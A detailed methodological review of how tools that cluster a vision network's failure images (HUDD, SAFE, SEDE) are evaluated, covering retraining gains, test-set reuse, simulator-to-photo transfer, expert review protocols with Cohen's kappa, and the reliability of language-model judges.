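The silhouette index is close to 1 when clusters are compact and well separated. Attaoui and colleagues use it to choose one of SAFE's clustering thresholds and the number of features it keeps. A high silhouette index for SAFE's clusters therefore shows that these settings score well on the measure used to choose them.

Fahmy and colleagues compared SEDE's first search with DeepNSGA-II, an established algorithm for finding varied test images, and ran both for the same number of hours. SEDE's search ended with more varied images for FLD (0.211 against 0.185 on their scale) and about equally varied ones for the two head-pose networks. Variety is a fair measure here because both algorithms optimise for it and the comparison is meant to show which does so better.

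Checking the simulated images independently requires a measure that was not used to make them. SAFE's image features would work, because SEDE never uses them. A better check would be to show people a simulated image and ask which of several clusters of photographs it belongs to.

### Gains from retraining

A correct finding should also help to repair the network. Fahmy and colleagues tested this by retraining each network with images that HUDD chose from a pool of new ones, and comparing the result with two baselines. Both baselines label as many random images from the pool as HUDD selects. One trains only on the images that the network gets wrong, and the other trains on all of them. Each method duplicates images until all three training sets are the same size. The table shows average accuracies over ten repetitions.

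| Network | Before | HUDD | Better baseline | HUDD's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GD | 95.95% | 96.23% | 95.80% | 0.43 |
| OC | 88.03% | 94.41% | 92.33% | 2.08 |
| HPD | 44.07% | 68.13% | 66.73% | 1.40 |
| FLD | 44.99% | 75.23% | 73.83% | 1.40 |
| TSR | 81.65% | 93.03% | 92.73% | 0.30 |
| OD | 84.12% | 97.04% | 96.67% | 0.37 |

The HUDD paper's introduction reports that accuracy improves by up to 30.24 percentage points. That figure is FLD's gain over the original network, and retraining with random images achieves 28.84 of those points. The last column shows HUDD's gain over random images, which ranges from 0.30 to 2.08 points. For the traffic-sign network, TSR, this gain is about 38 of 12,631 test images.

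It isn't clear that most of these leads are real. Fahmy and colleagues report an effect size for each comparison, which is the probability that a randomly chosen HUDD run beats a randomly chosen baseline run. They say that a value above 0.56 suggests a significant difference, but 0.56 is the conventional threshold for a small effect, not for statistical significance. With ten runs per method, the value has to reach 0.77 before a Mann–Whitney test, a standard comparison of two sets of results, gives a p-value below 5%. Against the baseline that trains on all the random images, HUDD reaches 0.77 only for OC, the network that detects whether an eye is open. For FLD and the eyeglasses network, OD, the value is 0.60, which chance would easily produce.

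For HPD, the baseline that trains only on misclassified images started with 481 random labelled images, of which the network got an average of 12.7 wrong. The procedure then duplicated those images until there were 697, about 55 copies of each. Accuracy on the test set rose by 22.66 points, nearly as much as with the images HUDD chose. About 13 distinct images are unlikely to have taught the network so much. HPD had probably not finished learning after its original ten rounds of training, so any further training would have helped. The experiment has no control in which the network trains for longer on its old images alone, so it can't show how much of HUDD's 24-point gain came from the new ones.

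(The same figure undermines one of HUDD's assumptions. HUDD decides how many images to select on the assumption that the network fails as often on the pool as on the test set. For HPD, the failure rates were about 3% and 56%.)

### Using the test set twice

HUDD clusters the test images on which the network failed. It then selects the pool images most similar to those test images, retrains the network on the selected images, and measures the improvement on the same test set. The network never trains on a test image, but HUDD uses the test set to choose the new training images. If the pool contains another photograph of a traffic sign or celebrity shown in a failed test image, HUDD is likely to pick it, and the network may then get that test image right without having learned anything general.

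Attaoui and colleagues say in the SAFE paper that SAFE leaves out new images on which the network fails for reasons not seen in the test set. Their stated aim is to raise the test score, which such images wouldn't do, and they assume that the test set reflects real conditions. The approach depends heavily on that assumption, but HUDD's developers warn that test sets can contain very few examples of a dangerous condition, which is one of their reasons for building the tool.

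Random selection doesn't use the test set, so the comparison favours HUDD. Splitting the test set in two before clustering would fix this. HUDD would cluster only the failures in one half, and the researchers would report the gain on the other. If the two halves improved equally, using the same test set for clustering and evaluation would not have biased the comparison.

A fairer baseline would also use the known failures, but without clusters. HUDD selects images largely by their similarity to individual failures, and uses the clusters only to determine how many images to take from each group and how often to duplicate them. To test whether the clusters contribute anything, one could again shuffle the failures among them and run the rest of HUDD unchanged. If the retrained network were just as accurate, the gain from retraining would not be evidence that the clusters are correct.

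### Better training data without a diagnosis

In the earlier cluster of blue-eyed people with turned heads, the turned heads cause the errors and eye colour is irrelevant. A tool that selects similar images will find more such people, and training on them will improve accuracy because it adds more examples of turned heads. An engineer who had blamed eye colour would see the accuracy rise and wrongly conclude that she was right.

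Retraining can also fail to improve a network even when the diagnosis is correct. One of HUDD's most useful findings is a cluster of eyes that look straight ahead, which the gaze network can only handle with a ninth class, rather than more images. A score based on retraining would not count this finding.

Retraining could test causes much better if researchers did it one cluster at a time. The HUDD paper takes its definition of a root cause from an ISO standard, which defines it as a source of a defect whose removal reduces or eliminates the defect. Researchers could therefore retrain with added images for a single cluster and check whether the failures in that cluster disappear while the others remain. If all clusters improve equally, they probably don't have separate causes, or the network only needed more training. This wouldn't take long for small networks. Judging from the HUDD paper's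 running times, selecting images and retraining took about three and a half minutes per repetition for OC, so treating its 14 clusters separately would take less than an hour.

### SEDE's larger gains

SEDE renders 50 new images for each cluster from the cluster's expression, rather than selecting images from a pool. Fahmy and colleagues compared the result with HUDD and with random simulated images, and measured accuracy on real photographs.

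| Network | Before | Random images | HUDD | SEDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLD | 80.06% | 77.41% | 79.94% | 86.14% |
| HPD-F | 51.65% | 44.33% | 45.80% | 56.15% |
| HPD-H | 51.03% | 55.57% | 60.65% | 69.68% |

These differences are far larger than HUDD's leads over its baselines, and all are statistically significant (p < 0.001). For FLD and HPD-H, SEDE is ahead in every run even under the least favorable comparison. But SEDE's lead over the better competitor can overstate how much it improves the network. For HPD-F the lead is 10.35 points, but SEDE improved on the original network by only 4.50. The other 5.85 points arise because retraining with HUDD made the network worse than it was before.

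HUDD may have performed poorly more because of the retraining procedure than because of the images it selected. HUDD normally retrains on the whole original training set plus its selected images, to avoid losing accuracy elsewhere. In this comparison, all three methods followed SEDE's procedure, which keeps every real training image but only 5% of the simulated ones. Fahmy and colleagues suggest that the retraining sets for HUDD and the random baseline contained too many easy images. HUDD might have avoided the loss with its own procedure.

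The result for each of the three methods also comes from the best of three retrained networks, chosen by accuracy on the test set. This shouldn't affect the ranking much, because all three methods have the same advantage, although a method whose results vary more will benefit more. But it inflates the gain over the original network. If accuracy varies between retrainings with a standard deviation of two points, the best of three will be about 1.7 points above the average. For HPD-F, that would be more than a third of the improvement. The usual solution is to choose the network on a separate set of images and use the test set once, at the end.

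The comparison between HUDD and SEDE has a more basic limitation as evidence about diagnosis. SEDE starts from HUDD's clusters, so both methods used the same groups of failures, and SEDE's lead can't mean that its groups are better. It suggests that rendering difficult images on demand is more effective than looking for them in a random pool, which may contain few.

### Do simulator results carry over to real images?

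HUDD's variance results come entirely from simulated images, but Fahmy and colleagues argue in the HUDD paper that real and simulated images show the same trends. HUDD found 14 clusters for one of the two networks that work with photographs and 20 for the other. They call these counts similar to the "11 to 17" for simulated images. The gains from retraining the two networks were also within the range for simulated images.

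The argument is weak. The range of cluster counts leaves out FLD, which works with simulated images and has 71 clusters, and the 20 clusters for traffic signs fall outside it anyway. The gains on simulated images range from 0.28 to 30.24 points, so almost any improvement would fit. Even equal numbers of clusters wouldn't mean that the clusters are equally good, because a clustering algorithm also divides meaningless data into groups.

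SAFE's results suggest the opposite. On the same two sets of photographs, SAFE found a median of 2 clusters for eyeglasses and 9 for traffic signs, compared with 24 to 64 for the simulated sets. By HUDD's reasoning, this would mean that SAFE behaves very differently on real images. The eyeglasses result is also a little suspicious, because a network that decides whether someone wears glasses can make only two kinds of mistake, and SAFE may have only separated those two. Comparing the clusters with the labels would quickly show whether it did.

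SEDE addresses the problem more directly, because it starts from real failures and describes them in the simulator's terms. But its networks perform very differently on simulated images and photographs. HPD-F gets 87% of random simulated heads right but only 52% of photographs, while FLD gets 43% of simulated images right and 80% of photographs. A feature of the photographs must cause HPD-F's extra failures, possibly one the simulator doesn't vary, such as skin texture or camera quality. A rule about head angles and lamp positions couldn't express that.

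The cluster that may be due to jewellery is a case of this kind. SEDE found no failing simulated images for it, which is harmless because the engineer at least knows that she has no explanation. It would be worse if SEDE gave her an explanation that is wrong for the photographs. This could happen because SEDE searches for any simulated image that produces a similar heatmap and makes the network fail. If the photographs fail because of a beard, a dark shadow on the chin might have the same effect inside the network, and SEDE would return a rule about the lamp. That rule would pass the test on 500 new images, because those also come from the simulator and the network does fail on the shadows.

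A simple check would catch some of these substitutions. The head-pose photographs come from BIWI, a public collection in which every picture has a measured head angle. Fahmy and colleagues used these angles to label the photographs, but one could also use them to count how many photographs in a cluster satisfy the head-angle part of its rule. If the rule says that the head is turned beyond 50 degrees and most people in the cluster face the camera, the rule doesn't describe the cluster. One could then check whether the network fails unusually often across all the photographs that satisfy the rule. This would repeat the 500-image test on real faces instead of rendered ones. The check wouldn't cover lighting, because BIWI doesn't measure it, but people could label the lighting in a few hundred pictures by eye.

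Some findings apply only to the simulator's images. One of HUDD's clusters for the gaze network contains faces in unlikely positions, which appear because the researchers couldn't fully control the simulator. SAFE found a similar cluster. The network does fail on these images, so the clusters are correct, but the sensible response is to repair the simulator. An engineer who treated them as a hazard would have to estimate how often drivers hold their heads in positions that may be impossible.

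The retraining results are the best evidence that something learned from simulated images carries over to real ones. Images rendered from SEDE's rules raised accuracy on real photographs for all three networks, and by more than random simulated images did. A more realistic simulator seems to help. HPD-F and HPD-H perform the same task and are tested on the same photographs, but HPD-F's images come from the simpler simulator. SEDE improved HPD-F's accuracy by 4.50 points and HPD-H's by 18.65. Random images from the more realistic simulator also raised accuracy slightly, while those from the simpler one lowered it. The two networks also differ in their training sets and in the number of images SEDE added, so realism may not account for the whole difference.

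For head poses, however, the real test photographs are about 500 pictures of one person. BIWI contains 20 people, but only two sat close enough to the camera to resemble a driver, and the researchers used one of them for fine-tuning. Every test image shares the peculiarities of the other person's face, hair and lighting, so the gain of 18.65 points is in effect a single observation of how well the method works for new people. Repeating the experiment with the two people swapped would give a second observation without new photographs.

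## Expert review

Researchers can ask specialists questions about a cluster that are hard to settle with a simulator or by retraining, such as whether drivers ever hold their heads in the position it shows. In an expert review, a few specialists judge the tool's output and their verdict is the result, whereas a user study measures how well a larger sample of people do a task with the tool.

*A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) is a user study of three established methods: fault trees (FTA), lists of the ways each part can fail (FMEA), and STPA, which looks for control actions that are unsafe in some circumstances. Participants' average effectiveness was 12% higher with STPA than with FMEA and 21% higher than with FTA, but STPA took them 28 minutes longer than FTA. Specialists who only read the finished analyses could have judged whether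 the hazards were real, but not how long an analyst needs to find them.

### Expert judgement in the HUDD evaluation

IEE's engineers were judging the amount of work when they agreed that 71 clusters were worth inspecting for the landmark network. HUDD clusters this network's failures separately for seven parts of the face, such as the mouth and the left eye, which gives about ten clusters for each. At five images per cluster, an engineer looks at 355 images, or 23% of the failures. Engineers who do this work can judge well whether it is worth their time. But Fahmy and colleagues don't say how many engineers they asked or what the engineers looked at, and agreeing to inspect the clusters doesn't mean the engineers found them correct.

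An expert probably also chose the four-pixel limit that decides when a landmark prediction counts as a failure. The HUDD paper says only that a small error is acceptable and does not name who set the limit. IEE is the likely source, because it knows how much error its software tolerates when it crops a picture to the eyes. The limit determines which images HUDD receives, so a three-pixel limit would produce more failures and perhaps different clusters. Rerunning HUDD at three and five pixels would show how much the results depend on the limit.

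The paper's conclusions depend most on the researchers' own inspection. HUDD's retraining step includes a safeguard against what they call spurious clusters, groups of diverse images with no clear common cause, so they expected the tool to produce some. But they found a plausible cause even for the ten clusters most likely to be spurious, those that had failed the test for explanatory clusters.

The HUDD paper says that looking through the clusters requires no particular skills, while the SEDE paper, from the same team, says that HUDD needs experts for it. Giving the same clusters to specialists and to untrained people would be an easy way to settle this.

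### Hindsight and partnership

A specialist can notice traits that no simulator parameter records, as the researchers did with the white teeth. She can also judge whether a condition occurs on the road and whether a second camera would help. She is much less qualified to judge whether the trait makes the network fail, because experience with cars doesn't reveal what a particular network has learned to respond to. Her verdict is therefore good evidence that a cluster is coherent, and evidence that its suggested cause is plausible.

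A reviewer's judgment that an explanation is plausible is suspect when she knows that the network failed. People who know an outcome tend to find it more predictable than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. If she sees five faces that the network got wrong, all with visible teeth, the teeth will look like an obvious problem. They might look just as obvious in five faces that the network got right, if someone told her it had got them wrong.

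IEE's engineers are partners in the project, so they are open to the same response bias as participants in a user study. They may also have picked up the researchers' assumptions about which causes to expect, in which case their agreement adds little evidence.

Researchers who automate hazard analysis with language models have run into the same difficulty. In *Welcome Your New AI Teammate* (2024), Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues object to earlier studies in which the user kept guiding the model and then assessed the result, because with enough guidance the model will produce text the user likes. They acknowledge a related weakness in their own work, which team members evaluated, and call for evaluation by independent experts.

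### A stronger protocol

An expert review of failure clusters could avoid most of these problems if it went as follows:

1. The organisers recruit at least two specialists, preferably three, who have no stake in the tool and haven't discussed its results with the developers.
2. Before anyone sees a cluster, they write down the criteria. Do the images share a visible trait? Could it plausibly make this network fail? Is it specific enough for an engineer to estimate how often it occurs? Each criterion needs an example of a cluster that passes and one that doesn't.
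3. The reviewers practise on clusters that won't count.
4. The organisers mix the tool's clusters with controls of the same sizes. Some controls are random groups of failures with the same correct and predicted labels. Others are groups of similar-looking images that the network got right.
5. Reviewers get the groups in random order, without learning which tool made them or which are controls.
6. Each reviewer works alone and describes the shared trait in words before accepting or rejecting the group.
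7. The organisers store these answers and calculate the agreement. Only then do the reviewers discuss their differences, and the organisers publish the original answers along with the final ones.

The acceptance rate for a tool's clusters is meaningful only in comparison with the rate for the controls. Suppose reviewers accept 30 of a tool's 40 clusters, or 75%. If they also accept 8 of 20 random groups, or 40%, the evidence for the tool is the 35-point difference. If they accept 15 of the 20, the two rates are equal and the review provides no evidence for the tool. Without controls, the success rate would be 75% in both cases.

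Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2024), in *Engineering Safety Requirements for Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models*, followed several of these steps. They had GPT-4 write a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), the document in which carmakers list hazardous events and rate their risk, for a function that steers around obstacles to avoid a collision. Nine safety experts from three companies, each with at least five years of relevant experience, received the analysis with a checklist and a form for comments. Each expert then clarified their comments in a separate meeting and gave an overall judgement on every criterion. The experts learned that an AI had written the analysis only after giving these judgements.

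This design removes prejudice for or against AI and keeps the experts from influencing one another, but the review had no control. Mixing in a human-written analysis of the same function under the same conditions would have shown how many faults these experts find in ordinary work. The team also used the experts' comments to improve the tool, so the improved version needs new reviewers.

### Cohen's kappa

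Two reviewers who accept most clusters will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed share of cases on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share expected if each decided independently at their own usual rate, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} .$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the level expected by chance, and negative for anything worse. Suppose that two experts review 40 clusters:

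| | Second expert accepts | Second expert rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert accepts | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| First expert rejects | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 28 | 12 | 40 |

The two experts agree on 30 of the 40 clusters, so $p_o = 0.75$. The first expert accepts 75% of clusters and the second accepts 70%. By chance, both would accept $0.75 \times 0.70 = 0.525$ of them and both would reject $0.25 \times 0.30 = 0.075$, so $p_e = 0.60$. Kappa is then $(0.75-0.60)/(1-0.60) = 0.375$, which means the experts achieve a little over a third of the possible agreement beyond chance. Forty clusters also give an imprecise estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.05 to 0.7. HUDD produced 47 clusters for the gaze, eye-opening and head-pose networks together, so reviewing all of them would give an only slightly more precise estimate.

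The same percentage of agreement can correspond to very different values of kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), two annotators checked 160 machine-generated test scenarios for AI agents for correct risk labels, realism and well-designed tools. They agreed on whether to pass or fail 147 of them (91.9%). If the 13 disagreements were split roughly evenly between the annotators, and both had failed 20 scenarios and passed the other 127, kappa would be about 0.7. With the same split, but no scenario that both had failed, kappa would be slightly below zero.

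Adding control groups that obviously make no sense to a review can also inflate kappa, because everyone rejects them. The organisers should therefore calculate kappa separately for the tool's clusters.

Agreement on the cause is harder to measure, since one reviewer may write "teeth showing" and another "mouth open". Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, met this problem when they compared STPA analyses by different language models. They first matched items by identifier and found total disagreement, because the models had used different names for the same things. They then switched to counting shared words, but comparing meanings with sentence embeddings gave match rates 43 to 61 percentage points higher than the word count for most types of item. With human reviewers, someone who doesn't know who wrote each description could decide which ones match, using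 a rule fixed in advance.

### Reviews of machine-written hazard analyses

Much of the recent expert evaluation in this area concerns hazard analyses by language models rather than clusters of images. In some studies, experts read the output and judge it. *AI-assisted HAZOP*, for example, had system experts review a model's analysis of a portable water production unit for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. (A HAZOP, or hazard and operability study, goes through a plant's design and asks what happens if a flow, pressure or temperature deviates from its intended value.)

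Other researchers compare the output with an analysis by experts. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues gave four models the same plant diagram and compared the models' worksheets with one that experts had prepared. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models*, Seldon (2025) compared models' hazard analyses, safety goals and requirements with those of experienced engineers.

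A reviewer who judges a tool's list of hazards can easily overlook a missing one, whereas comparing the list with an expert's exposes omissions. But in that comparison, a real hazard that the expert missed counts as an error by the tool. For failure clusters, reviewers could look through a random sample of failures and list the causes they suspect before they see any clusters. The organisers could then count the causes missing from the clusters and those missing from the reviewers' list.

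The largest such reference set is in *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It contains 3,000 HARA cases from industrial projects, all about a car that produces drive force when it shouldn't. Certified engineers wrote the original analyses in workshops. After a calibration phase, two functional-safety engineers independently reviewed each case, and a senior engineer settled their disagreements. The reviewers agreed on about 90% of the annotations.

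The reviewers' agreement of about 90% is less reassuring than it sounds, because much of it could be due to chance. Wu and colleagues give no kappa, but if each reviewer approved 90% of the annotations, they would agree on 82% by chance alone, which makes kappa about 0.44. The reviewers also started from existing answers, and people who check an answer are probably more likely to agree with it than people who have to produce their own.

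Wu and colleagues used the set to test how well nine language models could describe the hazardous event and rate its severity, exposure and controllability (how well a driver can avoid the harm). A lookup table turns these ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which determines how strict the safety requirements are. The models wrote plausible descriptions but rated risk badly. The best ASIL score was 0.261, where 1 is perfect and all levels count equally.

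In one case, a car was slowing down from 40 km/h with a pedestrian or cyclist crossing 33 metres ahead. The expert rated this easy to control and assigned level B, but a model wrongly rated it very hard to control. That one error raised the level to D, the strictest, and completely changed the safety requirements. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, also found weaknesses in the analyses of both ChatGPT and Gemini, although ChatGPT's were generally more comprehensive.

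### How far experts agree

A hazard analysis method is repeatable if different analysts get the same results when they apply it to the same system. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) explains how to test this by having several analysts work independently and comparing the hazards they find, but leaves such a study outside its scope. It notes that analysts with different perspectives draw different models of the same system, and that every later step of STPA depends on this model.

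Experts can agree closely when they classify documented events with a manual. In *Quantifying Interface Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms* (2026), two human-factors analysts independently coded 59 nuclear events by whether the operating procedure, the user interface or a combination of the two had contributed. Kappa was between 0.82 and 0.89. The analysts disagreed on eight events and settled these by rechecking the event narratives, root-cause analyses and corrective-action records.

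Some of those disagreements arose because a report mentioned a flaw in the interface without clearly identifying it as a cause. Reviewers of failure clusters will face this problem constantly, and they will have less evidence to work with. The nuclear analysts could consult investigators' reports, but no such report exists to explain why the gaze network misread a particular eye.

Experts agreed far less in a study from outside engineering. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to mental-health messages on eight factors, using a calibrated rubric and shared instructions. The intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between the responses rather than between the raters, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. This is well below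 the 0.40 they cite as the usual minimum. Agreement was lowest on suicide and self-harm, where mistakes matter most.

The psychiatrists disagreed systematically. Some were consistently stricter than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, and interviews revealed different philosophies of care. One put safety first, while another cared more about keeping the person engaged. Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging such ratings produces a compromise that none of the experts holds, and that adding more raters wouldn't help.

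Failure clusters probably fall between the nuclear events and the psychiatric ratings. Whether five faces all look left is nearly a factual question, so a low kappa would suggest unclear criteria or a bad cluster. Reviewers deciding whether a shadow on the face is serious enough to require a second camera will also be influenced by how cautious they are. A senior engineer's deciding vote there can hide a disagreement that the people responsible for the product would want to know about. If one reviewer in three considers a cluster dangerous, the published result should include that view and the reasons for it.

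### Models as reviewers

Since specialists are scarce, researchers increasingly ask a language model to judge instead. The judge in SAFARI, Qwen3.6-Max, receives the driving scenario, the expert's reference answer and the answer under review. It uses a written rubric to score the answer from 1 to 5 on one of four criteria, such as whether the answer covers everyone at risk. On 180 outputs that certified engineers had also rated, the rank correlation between the judge's scores and the engineers' was 0.81 to 0.95, depending on the criterion.

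These correlations are high, but correlation measures whether two raters put answers in the same order, not whether they give the same scores. A judge that scored every answer one point too high would correlate perfectly with the experts and yet accept answers they reject. This matters a great deal when deciding whether a cluster is good enough to use in a safety analysis, though it matters little when ranking models.

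The judge was also given the expert's answer, so it mostly had to compare two texts. A new cluster of failing images comes with no reference answer, so the reviewer has to judge the hazard directly. The closest task in SAFARI is the risk rating, on which all nine models did badly. Prompting them to reason step by step made one dangerous error more common. They dismissed 41.0% of cases with a real safety level as needing only ordinary quality management, up from 14.9%.

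Language models tend to give higher scores to text from their own family of models. To check for this, Wu and colleagues had both Qwen3.6-Max and GPT-5.5 score the outputs of two Qwen models. The two judges' correlations with the experts' ratings differed by at most 0.027. But this check can't detect the simplest form of favouritism, a constant bonus. If the Qwen judge added half a point to every Qwen answer, its correlation with the experts on those answers wouldn't change. Comparing the two judges' average scores would reveal the bonus. Model judges are also known to favour longer answers and whichever of two answers comes first, so an organiser should at least repeat each comparison with the order reversed.

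Researchers can test whether a model could stand in for an expert. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), which is about cancer research, adds a model's answers to those of three experts and checks whether agreement within the group falls. This test is sensible but lenient, because three of the six pairs in the enlarged group don't include the model. If experts agree with each other 80% of the time and the model agrees with them 60% of the time, average agreement falls only to 70%. A stricter test would compare the model with two of the experts, then compare the third expert with the same two.

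A judge of image clusters would have to be a vision-language model, which accepts pictures as well as text. A reasonable prompt would contain several images from the cluster, several that the network got right, and the written criteria, and would ask for the shared trait before the verdict. The model should get the same random controls as human reviewers. It should also get unpublished clusters, because a model trained on the HUDD paper could recall the white teeth from the text instead of identifying them in the images. Nouri and colleagues chose an unfamiliar driving function for a similar reason. Without a description of the function, GPT-4 listed sensible hazards for emergency braking, which is well documented in public, but not for the newer steering function.

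The most serious risk is that the tool and the judge share the same weaknesses. SAFE groups images by features from a network trained on public photographs, and vision-language models also learn largely from public images. Both may respond strongly to hair and glasses and weakly to the angle of a lamp. Suppose 20% of a tool's clusters are wrong. If the judge accepts one in ten of those, 2% of all clusters are undetected errors. If it shares the tool's weaknesses and accepts eight in ten, the figure rises to 16%, and the tool appears more accurate because the judge agrees with it more often.

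Tetteh and colleagues' evaluation of their AI-assisted STPA tool is a cautionary case because the tool analysed itself. They derived eight governance principles by applying STPA to tools of this kind, then checked whether their tool would rediscover them when it analysed its own design. A pair of stronger models recovered all eight, and a weaker pair recovered three. If the original list omitted a hazard, this test couldn't show that the models had missed it too. The team also compared a model judge with its own text scanner, which searches the analysis for set patterns of words, and agreement between the two was 0.39 (kappa). Without human ratings, it's unclear which was wrong when they disagreed.

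Agreement between two models is weak protection against error if both learned from similar data. People would have to check a random sample of the clusters the judge accepted, as well as the ones it rejected, because any error the tool and the judge share will be among the accepted ones.

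## Whether the substitute measures agree with what people can do

HUDD and SAFE should spare engineers from looking through every failure, and their developers estimate the saving without timing anyone. They assume that an engineer looks at five images from each cluster. If a tool sorts $n$ failure-inducing images into $k$ clusters, the share of the failures that she inspects is

$$\frac{5k}{n} .$$

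For HUDD, this share ranges from 1.49% to 22.84%. The SAFE figures are medians over ten trainings, except for FLD.

| Network | HUDD clusters | Images to inspect | Share with HUDD | SAFE clusters | Share with SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GD | 16 | 80 | 1.49% | 25 | 2.24% |
| OC | 14 | 70 | 13.83% | 26 | 26.15% |
| HPD | 17 | 85 | 5.38% | 24 | 7.99% |
| FLD | 71 | 355 | 22.84% | 64 | 20.5% |
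| TSR | 20 | 100 | 4.31% | 9 | 1.93% |
| OD | 14 | 70 | 8.35% | 2 | 1.22% |

The number of images is more informative than the share. GD and OC require almost the same work with HUDD, but the shares differ by a factor of nine because GD had over ten times as many failures. The share also improves when a tool merges unrelated failures. If HUDD had put all the GD failures into one cluster, the share would have been 0.09%.

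The comparison also assumes that an engineer without a tool would look at every failure. She could instead look at 80 random GD failures, which takes as long as inspecting HUDD's clusters. A cause behind 5% of the failures would have a 98% chance of appearing in her sample at least once, and a cause behind 1% would have a 55% chance. Clusters may well do better, because one example among 80 pictures is easy to overlook, but we can't tell that from the ratio.

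### Are five images enough?

Attaoui and colleagues tested the five-image assumption in their questionnaire for 19 PhD students. Each student saw 5 images from a cluster for one network, 10 for another and 15 for the third, and could tick any of 21 sentences or "None of the above". The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Network | 5 images | 10 images | 15 images |
|---|---|---|---|
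| GD | 80% | 88% | 67% |
| OC | 83% | 83% | 86% |
| HPD | 100% | 83% | 67% |
| All | 89% | 84% | 74% |

The five-image percentages fit only one breakdown of the 19 students, in which 4 of 5 answered correctly for GD, 5 of 6 for OC and 8 of 8 for HPD. The difference between the networks therefore comes from two wrong answers, though Attaoui and colleagues suggest that HPD was easiest because its simulator draws whole faces, while the other two networks use close-ups of eyes.

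The suggestion that stray images cause trouble in larger sets is plausible. If 90% of a cluster's images share a trait, five random images will all show it 59% of the time, but fifteen will all show it only 21% of the time. A student who expects the trait in every image is therefore more likely to make a mistake with fifteen.

However, an engineer sometimes needs to see the stray images. Suppose that 5% of the images in a cluster fail for a second reason. An engineer who looks at five images will see none of that 5% about 77% of the time, compared with 46% for an engineer who looks at fifteen. Five images may be enough to name a cluster's main trait, but too few to check for a second cause of failure.

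The questionnaire also gives some support to variance reduction as a measure of coherence. The answer key came from simulator settings, so the students' success shows that people can usually see what those settings record. But every SAFE cluster for these networks had at least one parameter with half the usual variance, so the experiment couldn't show whether people do worse on clusters with lower scores. Adding HUDD's OC clusters would have helped, because six of the 14 had no such parameter.

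The closed questions made scoring objective but also limited which mistakes a student could make. Someone who thought the network failed on blue eyes had no matching sentence to tick. The experiment therefore can't show how often people invent a wrong cause, which is the mistake most likely to mislead a safety analysis. No one checked whether the network fails unusually often on new images that fit the chosen sentence.

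### Testing people's own descriptions

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, had people describe groups of photographs in their own words and then tested the descriptions on other images. They trained a network to recognise objects in COCO photographs and studied its natural errors on airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Two slice-discovery tools, Domino and PlaneSpot, each produced 20 groups of photographs on which the network did badly, and 20 random groups of the network's errors served as a baseline. The baseline is valuable because, as *Two4Two* (2021) points out, many human studies of explanation methods have none.

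The participants were 15 computer science students with some training in machine learning. Each saw 12 groups, in random order and without knowing which tool had produced them. For each group, a participant saw 20 photographs with the network's errors marked in red, described a condition under which the network does badly, and selected the photographs that matched it. Three participants described each group, which gave 180 descriptions.

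To check a description, Johnson and colleagues used an image-search model to find likely matches and confirmed up to 40 by hand. They counted the description as correct if the network's accuracy on these images was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on the object in general. They could score only the 136 descriptions with at least 15 matching images. The counts below are reconstructed from the published percentages.

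| | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct descriptions | 18 of 51 (35%) | 20 of 41 (49%) | 32 of 44 (73%) |
| Photographs that fit the description, out of 20 | 8.8 | 12.8 | 12.9 |

Domino clearly helped people more than looking at random errors did. PlaneSpot's advantage over random errors was not statistically significant, and neither was Domino's over PlaneSpot. This result counts against PlaneSpot, which two of the researchers, Plumb and Johnson, had helped to develop.

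Participants found about as many matching photographs for PlaneSpot's groups as for Domino's, and rated the two tools' groups about equally easy to describe. A researcher who relied on either measure would have missed the possible 24-point difference in correctness.

Coherence didn't predict correctness for individual groups either. The correlation between the number of matching photographs and the size of the accuracy gap was 0.08 (p = 0.47). Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of the tools' groups. With about 85 descriptions, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.14 to 0.29, which rules out a strong relationship but not a weak one.

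Johnson and colleagues think the tools cause this problem by favouring photographs the network gets wrong. Suppose a network misses 10% of all giraffes, including 10% of those next to trees. A tool could return 20 photographs of giraffes next to trees, 15 of which the network got wrong. Because the group is coherent, anyone who looks at it will wrongly conclude that the trees cause the errors.

This mistake is more likely with HUDD and SAFE because their clusters contain only failures. The students could see some successes among their 20 photographs, but several still asked for more, and one wanted to retrieve other images to see how good the description was. Johnson and colleagues suggest that future tools should look for counterexamples, meaning images that fit the user's description but the network gets right. With a simulator, an engineer could do this by rendering new images that fit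 her description. SEDE's rules were checked in the same way on 500 new images, except that a program wrote the descriptions.

The participants also disagreed about what they saw. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the tools' groups, and all three gave different ones for 30%. Everyone described one PlaneSpot group as "broccoli on pizza", but most groups were less obvious. If engineers disagree as much about HUDD's clusters, a cluster doesn't have one interpretation that a researcher can mark as right or wrong, and its value depends on who looks at it.

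The excluded descriptions matter for safety analysis because a condition with fewer than 15 matching photographs may just be rare. If all 44 were wrong, the success rates would be 30% for random errors, 33% for PlaneSpot and 53% for Domino. Under this harsh assumption, PlaneSpot would have almost no advantage over random errors.

Benchmarks with planted faults would not have reliably predicted these results. PlaneSpot did better than Domino on SpotCheck's shapes and on planted faults in COCO photographs, but people did better with Domino on natural faults in the same collection. Domino usually did better than PlaneSpot on the dcbench tests, which agrees with the human results. However, one network and 15 students are too few to conclude that dcbench is the better benchmark.

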